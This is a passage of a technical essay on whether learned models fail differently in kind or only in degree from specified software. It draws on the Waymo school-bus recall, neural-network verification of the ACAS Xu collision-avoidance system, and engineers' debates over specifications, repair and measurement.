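Outside the laboratory, evidence usually comes from individual incidents. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, including some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them.

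In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Stopping for a school bus is an ordinary part of driving, and the law on it is easy to state. The failures by Waymo's cars occurred on streets where the company offered its service, so they were inside the declared domain, and they recurred in the same kind of situation. But nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met and handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

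It is unclear how much learned models contributed to the failures. Waymo uses them to recognise objects and predict their movements, but the public explanations describe what the cars did without identifying which component failed. A model may have misread the bus's signals, or the path-planning software may have treated a stop as complete too early. Waymo said that the car in Atlanta approached from an angle at which the lights and stop arm were not visible. If so, that failure was partly due to what the sensors could see. The recall is good evidence that a system with learned parts failed on ordinary inputs, but weak evidence that the learned parts caused the failure.

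### The same collision-avoidance logic as a table and as networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows a closer comparison because engineers produced its decision logic in two forms. The system takes the position, direction and speed of another aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

For the first form, engineers calculated the five advisories' scores in advance for each point on a grid of possible situations and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. For the second form, they trained 45 small neural networks (learned models built from layers of simple arithmetic units) to reproduce the table's scores. Together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes.

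Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a prototype of these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so their method splits a unit into its two cases only when the equations require it.

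"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) reports checks on neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For 42 of the networks, it proves that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also reports a counterexample to a different property, which was checked on one network. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advisory was "weak left", that network was supposed to continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict", but in at least one such situation it gave another advisory. Nothing was wrong with the input, and ordinary testing could easily have missed the failure.

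The table form of the logic may also have had faults. Jeannin and colleagues (2015) proved when advisories from ACAS X, the related system for large aircraft, are safe, and found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with their result. Bak and Tran (2022) studied the networks over whole encounters instead of single advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight, and still found encounters in which the prototype networks led to a collision. Showing that compressing the table caused these collisions would require running the same encounters with the original table.

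Verification has since become much faster. Researchers have held an annual competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020, and the ACAS Xu networks are one of its standard tests. The leading tools now settle most of the questions about those networks within a couple of minutes, while some took Katz and colleagues hours or longer. α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2025, calculates limits on what each layer can output and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. The competition now includes image classifiers many times larger than the ACAS Xu networks.

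These methods still face two difficulties. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed inputs that made verified networks fail because of rounding. The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. ACAS Xu has only a few numerical inputs, and its designers can say what should happen when another aircraft is directly ahead. For an image classifier, researchers usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture will not change the answer. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier recognises pedestrians, because nobody has specified which of all possible pictures contain one.

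## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Software written to a specification and learned models both fail on ordinary inputs, but engineers disagree about whether learned models fail in a new way or only more often. The question becomes testable if a difference in kind means a property that every program of one sort has and no program of the other sort has, because a single counterexample would then refute a claimed difference in kind. A difference in degree can still be very large, and its size may matter more to someone choosing between two systems than how it is classified.

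### Arguments for a difference in kind

The main argument concerns specifications. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, software engineering researchers Kästner, Kang and Apel point out that a specification settles whether each output of an ordinary component is right or wrong. Programmers would say that a name-sorting routine that got 98% of lists right had a bug, but the developers of an image classifier that labels 98% of pictures correctly ask whether that is good enough for the purpose. One mislabelled picture violates no specification, so "bug" loses its usual meaning.

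Blame also becomes harder to assign. Kästner and colleagues describe a program that used three models in turn to write captions. It captioned a photograph of a cake made of nappies "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One model had detected a blender with low confidence, another had produced the odd sentence, and a third had picked it from a list. None had a specification that would show which was at fault. On the Mars Climate Orbiter, by contrast, a document required newton-seconds, so everyone could agree that the SM_FORCES software was wrong.

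Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write that in machine learning "failure is inherent due to generalisation and uncertainty". A model learns from a limited set of examples and has to extend them to inputs it has never met. They use a standard formula from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do:

D, S ⊨ R

A specification S should ensure that the system meets its requirements R whenever the assumptions D about its surroundings are true and the machine behaves as S prescribes. In conventional engineering, people write S down, but in a learned system much of S comes from training, and D is partly implicit in the training data.

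One study tested a simulated car that combined a learned pedestrian detector with ordinary braking software. The car failed to brake in some scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what a missing specification costs. They went through the verification and testing methods that the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. They then calculated what share engineers could still use:

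| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

A large neural network that recognises pedestrians has both problems.

### Arguments for a difference in degree

Kästner and colleagues conclude that the difference is one of degree. They think the lack of specifications for learned systems seems fundamentally new only "at first sight", because engineers have always worked with weak and wrong ones. Their example is a telephone system in which separate teams developed call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works on its own, but when a call reaches a busy line, both try to handle it.

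Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the "incorrect assumption that AI is a completely novel or alien technology". They cite the Therac-25, where overconfidence in the design led people to discount incidents, and the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had argued to regulators that the new subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe, much as the Ariane project relied on the inertial unit's record on Ariane 4. Kroll and his co-authors also stress that accidents can happen when every component follows its specification. Their evidence is mostly about organisations, however. It shows that similar pressures and oversights lead to accidents with both sorts of system, but the programs themselves could still fail differently.

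Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that estimating risk from the measured failure rates of parts already works badly for ordinary software, and gives a race condition as an example. AECL's unexplained probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for selecting the wrong mode shows how misleading such numbers can be. Khlaaf writes that learned models suffer from "similar and even further limitations", which is a claim about degree. But she also says that general-purpose models have no defined operating domain, which makes their risks intractable to evaluate. She proposes defining a domain for each use, so she does not regard this difference as permanent.

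Conventional programs can also contain false assumptions about the world. Surfing Complexity's *Model error* (2025), a blog post on software incidents, describes a program that treated a phone number and email address in a text message as the sender's. People now call similar mistakes by language models "hallucinations", but the blogger thinks traditional software is just as vulnerable to such mistakes.

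The formula that Bennaceur and colleagues use describes Ariane 5 as well as it describes any learned system. The inertial unit met its requirements when D was Ariane 4's flight path and failed when D was Ariane 5's.

### Engineers argue over the word "systematic"

Safety engineers debated the question in December 2019 on a mailing list at Bielefeld University. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) posted a link to Microsoft's classification of machine-learning failures. Jones (2019) replied that "Machine learned models are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as people expect. Ladkin objected that Jones had given no reasons. Pai (2019) noticed that the classification mixed failures of the learned component with mistakes in building it.

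Hunter (2019) thought it "a bit too early to dismiss ML failures as just software or systematic failures". He tested them against the definition in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and engineers can eliminate it by changing the design or the manufacturing process. He thought machine-learning failures met the first condition, since they come from the learning process, the environment and the data. He left open whether they met the second, which he said might depend on whether the system keeps learning after validation.

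Ladkin doubted even the first condition. A network carries out trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he did not think anyone could determine the effect of the rounding. Hunter's last message did not address this.

Ladkin's objection is about predictability. Rounding follows fixed rules, so the same calculations in the same order give the same result, even if nobody can work it out beforehand. The order can change on shared servers, which is one reason the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested gave varying results. But sensitivity to the order of events also defines a race condition, and Khlaaf counts race conditions as systematic. A model that no longer learns therefore passes Hunter's first test about as well as the Therac-25 does. His second test, whether engineers can eliminate the failure, is harder to pass.

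### Eight properties compared

| Property | Gap between specified software and learned models | Counterexample to a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| A specification exists | Degree; it depends mostly on the task | ACAS Xu's networks had stated properties, while AECL had little written specification for the Therac-25 |
| An oracle exists | None that comes from learning itself | Anyone can check a pedestrian label, but the orbiter's navigators could not see what was wrong with the SM_FORCES figures |
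| Repeatability | Degree | The fault at Tyler came and went with typing speed |
| Density and scatter of failures | Degree for density, often large; scatter is unsettled | Student programs in Kelly's experiment failed on 27% of inputs |
| Repair without side effects | Degree, but probably the widest gap | IBM's fixes sometimes introduced new faults |
| Shared faults across copies | None for identical copies | Both Ariane 5 inertial units failed |
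| Possibility of proof | Degree for small networks; no useful proof yet for open-ended tasks | Researchers proved properties of 42 ACAS Xu networks |
| Predictability to the user | Not shown | The Tyler operator's screen confirmed the wrong settings |

A specification is a rule that people write in advance, whereas an oracle only has to judge the output at hand. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, though nobody can write the rule for doing so. SM_FORCES, by contrast, had an exact specification, but nobody compared its output with a correct calculation. Carnegie Mellon's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, course material on machine learning, treats the lack of an oracle as a problem for testing both software and models. Human oracles are slow. Knight and Leveson could check a million inputs because a 28th program supplied the answers, but checking a million photographs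 takes a great deal of human labour.

Learned systems do fail more often, although the figures come from different tasks. The most accurate of the fifteen agents failed about one attempt in five. Knight and Leveson's student programs failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, and NATS processed 15 million flight plans before one stopped both of its systems. The failure rates of Kelly's programs overlap with those of the agents, though his inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

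Scatter is less clear. Ammann and Knight found that the failure regions of ordinary programs were solid patches, and the same should be true of networks like those for ACAS Xu. Once it is settled which units have positive inputs, each advisory's score is a linear function of the input x. Suppose that advisory i is correct, but the network prefers j because it has a lower score. This happens where

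(aⱼ − aᵢ) · x + (bⱼ − bᵢ) < 0,

with a and b as the constants for each advisory. The inequality describes everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the failures fill patches with flat sides instead of lying at isolated points. There may be an enormous number of patches, because each combination of active units has its own constants. Requests in ordinary language have no such simple geometry. Two sentences can mean the same thing and share hardly any words, so a failure that disappears when the user rephrases the request looks scattered to the user, whatever is happening inside the model.

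Identical copies of a learned model protect against shared faults no better than identical copies of a program do. Agents whose behaviour varies between attempts have a small advantage, because a second attempt may succeed, as it may when a race condition makes a program fail, but somebody still has to recognise which attempt was right.

Users of learned models also have more chances to learn from failures because more failures occur, but it is hard to recognise the conditions that trigger them. An agent's stated confidence is a poor warning, though the crew of a 787 would have had even less warning of an overflowing counter.

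### Whether a learned model can have a bug

*Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of Carnegie Mellon's online textbook, contains two tests that show how the meaning of "correct" differs between conventional and learned software. The first requires a function that calculates the next date to return 1 March 2011 when given 28 February 2011. The second passes a learned model if its accuracy on a set of labelled examples is above 90%, so the model can get some examples wrong and still pass.

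In the terms used for the lift, the date function has to satisfy

f(x) is correct for every x in the declared domain,

while the model has to satisfy

Σ p(x) ≤ ε, summed over every x in its failure region F,

where ε is the error rate that people have agreed to accept. If ε is zero, the second condition says that no input that ever occurs in use may fail. Ordinary correctness is then close to a special case of the statistical sort, which favours the view that the difference is one of degree.

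The first condition doesn't depend on p(x), so it holds however people use the program, whereas the second can stop being true when the operational profile changes, even if the model stays the same. Conventional software also has statistical targets, such as those in aviation, and Salay and Czarnecki note that its bugs give it an "error rate" too. But its engineers usually have an exact requirement underlying the statistical one.

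A learned model can also break an exact rule. Airlines' policies on refunds and identity checks are written instructions, and GPT-5.5 broke at least one such rule on about 6% of τ-bench tasks. By the criterion Kästner and colleagues apply to ordinary components, these wrong results are evidence of a bug. Engineers cannot point to a faulty line of code, which makes the bug harder to repair, but the model still broke the rule.

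Mistakes in building a model are bugs in a plainer sense. According to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), some researchers trained Covid-19 detectors using scans of children as the healthy comparison group. The models distinguished adults from children. Someone could trace this to a specific decision about the data, as engineers traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a missing conversion factor of 4.45.

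It is also harder to say what counts as a bug in ordinary software than this comparison suggests. Communications of the ACM's *What Is a ‘Bug’?* observes that, apart from obvious crashes, most bugs are "not so clear cut". The Therac-25's designers deliberately let operators press "P" to continue after a treatment pause, and people could argue over whether that was a bug or a bad decision.

### Repair without side effects

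Hunter's question about whether engineers can eliminate a failure applies most directly to repair. CrowdStrike repaired its sensor by making it check the length of a list before reading from it. An engineer can see from the code that the check matters only when a file would make the sensor read past the end of the list. Every file that worked before should therefore still work, and engineers can conclude this without testing them all.

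Retraining a neural network to fix some errors can introduce others, because it usually adjusts numbers that the network also uses for many other inputs. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 test images, and after retraining it mislabels 400. Retraining could have corrected 200 errors and introduced 100 new ones. Accuracy would rise from 95% to 96%, but some users would find that something they relied on had stopped working.

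Specified software has side effects of this sort too. Developers changed a working thruster equation for the Mars Climate Orbiter and lost a conversion factor. Adams found at IBM that installing a fix could be worse than waiting. In each case, though, a careful reviewer could in principle have found the mistake by reading the code before anyone ran it.

Engineers can sometimes repair a learned system without retraining it, by adding specified software around the model. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose cruise control, emergency braking and map may suggest different speeds. The car can always choose the lowest. This rule is easy to inspect and limits the harm when one component suggests going too fast, but it does not help when a component brakes for no reason.

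Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish changing the system from restating its requirements or narrowing its domain. Narrowing the domain is harder than it looks. If the simulated car fails in extreme fog, its makers can declare that it is not for use in those conditions, but the car then has to recognise them, and the National Academies warn that a detector built with machine learning will make errors of its own. Declaring the limit also does not excuse earlier failures.

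The evidence supports a large difference in degree. Engineers can often show, by reading a conventional program, which behaviour a repair will leave unchanged. This comes closest to a difference in kind, but it has exceptions. For small networks, the methods used to prove properties of ACAS Xu could in principle also prove that a retrained version agrees with the old one over a stated range of inputs. In a large conventional system such reasoning can fail, as Knight's engineers found when removing the new code increased the firm's losses.

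### The program or the task

The argument from missing specifications is weaker if the specification is missing because of the task, not because of learning. Salay and Czarnecki attribute the gap to the task, arguing that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", so people also need examples. Engineers chose machine learning for perception because they could not write the specification.

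If so, it should be possible to find both sorts of program on both sorts of task, and it is:

| | People wrote the program's rules | The program learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| People can largely specify the task | SM_FORCES, flight-plan processing | ACAS Xu's networks |
| People can specify the task only in part | CrowdStrike's rules for spotting attacks | Pedestrian detection |

Engineers wrote CrowdStrike's detection rules by hand, but nobody can list every possible attack. A rule that misses a new attack therefore doesn't violate a specification, and neither does a classifier that misses a pedestrian. The July 2024 outage, however, came from a part of the sensor that did have an exact specification, the number of values it had to supply.

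The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems, but their designers could state rules for them. When Katz and colleagues found that one network broke one of these rules on a valid input, this was a fault in the full sense because it violated a specification.

Having a specification doesn't make a program safe. Mars Polar Lander probably shut off its engines because nobody had written down that its leg sensors gave a false signal. Hollander (2025), of the testing company Foretellix, calls this a "spec bug", meaning that the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. He suggests that such bugs may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy, though his company has a commercial interest in the problem. Learned systems can have the same defect. Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating medical care that used patients' past costs to represent how ill they were. Black patients in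 the United States spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though it predicted costs faithfully.

A defender of the difference in kind might reply that the training data are the specification, and a uniquely poor one. The National Academies similarly hold that data specify what a learned component should do, but always incompletely. Safety then depends on the model giving sensible answers for cases between its examples, and models can learn the wrong pattern. One model relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A written rule covers cases that nobody has listed. For example, "never move with the doors open" applies to every journey a lift will ever make, while records of a million journeys cover only those journeys.

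This is the best version of the argument, and it is largely right about pedestrian detection. But it doesn't separate all learned models from all specified software, because engineers can add written rules to a learned system and test or prove that it follows them. These rules will be partial, whereas CompCert's developers knew what a correct compiler should do. A car's designers could require, for instance, that slightly darkening a photograph must not make the model miss a pedestrian it had detected. That rule is easy to check, but it does not cover pedestrians the model never detected. According to the National Academies, formal proofs cover only narrow classes of such properties and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

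The distinction between tasks explains most of the missing specifications and much of the difficulty with proof, but not why an agent breaks an airline's written rules. Those rules are a specification, and an ordinary program could enforce parts of them, such as refusing any refund until the customer has passed an identity check. The agent's failures on those parts come from how developers built the program, and engineers can't find the cause by reading it. There are therefore two differences, one in what people can specify and one in what they can read, and many arguments about kind and degree treat them as one.

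### Measurements that would settle the disputed properties

ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison than a flight-plan processor and a chatbot, which perform different tasks, because its logic exists both as a table and as networks. Researchers could run both versions through the same encounters, count the failures, and then map the failure regions on a fine grid, as Ammann and Knight did. If the networks failed at the same overall rate but in many more and smaller regions, learned models' failures would be more scattered, and the task could not be the reason.

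The useful figure for repair is how many inputs a change breaks for every one it fixes. In the invented example above, retraining broke 100 images and fixed 200, a ratio of 0.5. Software companies and AI developers could both calculate this by running the old and new versions of their systems on the same inputs. By the rule p ≈ 3 ÷ n, they would need to test 30,000 previously correct inputs without a new failure to show with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than one in 10,000 such inputs.

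Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately trained models would show whether such models share faults more than separately written programs do. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs independently, both should fail on one input in 10,000. Researchers would need to vary the training data and the developers as well as the random starting point, because models trained on the same pictures may all fail on the kinds of picture missing from that set.

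Testing whether users can predict a system's failures requires human participants. They could work with a system for several days, then rank new cases by how likely it is to get them wrong. Random guessing would rank a failed case above a successful one half the time. Some participants should use conventional software with known faults, including one that depends on timing, and its overall failure rate should match the learned model's. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure how often participants had seen each system fail.
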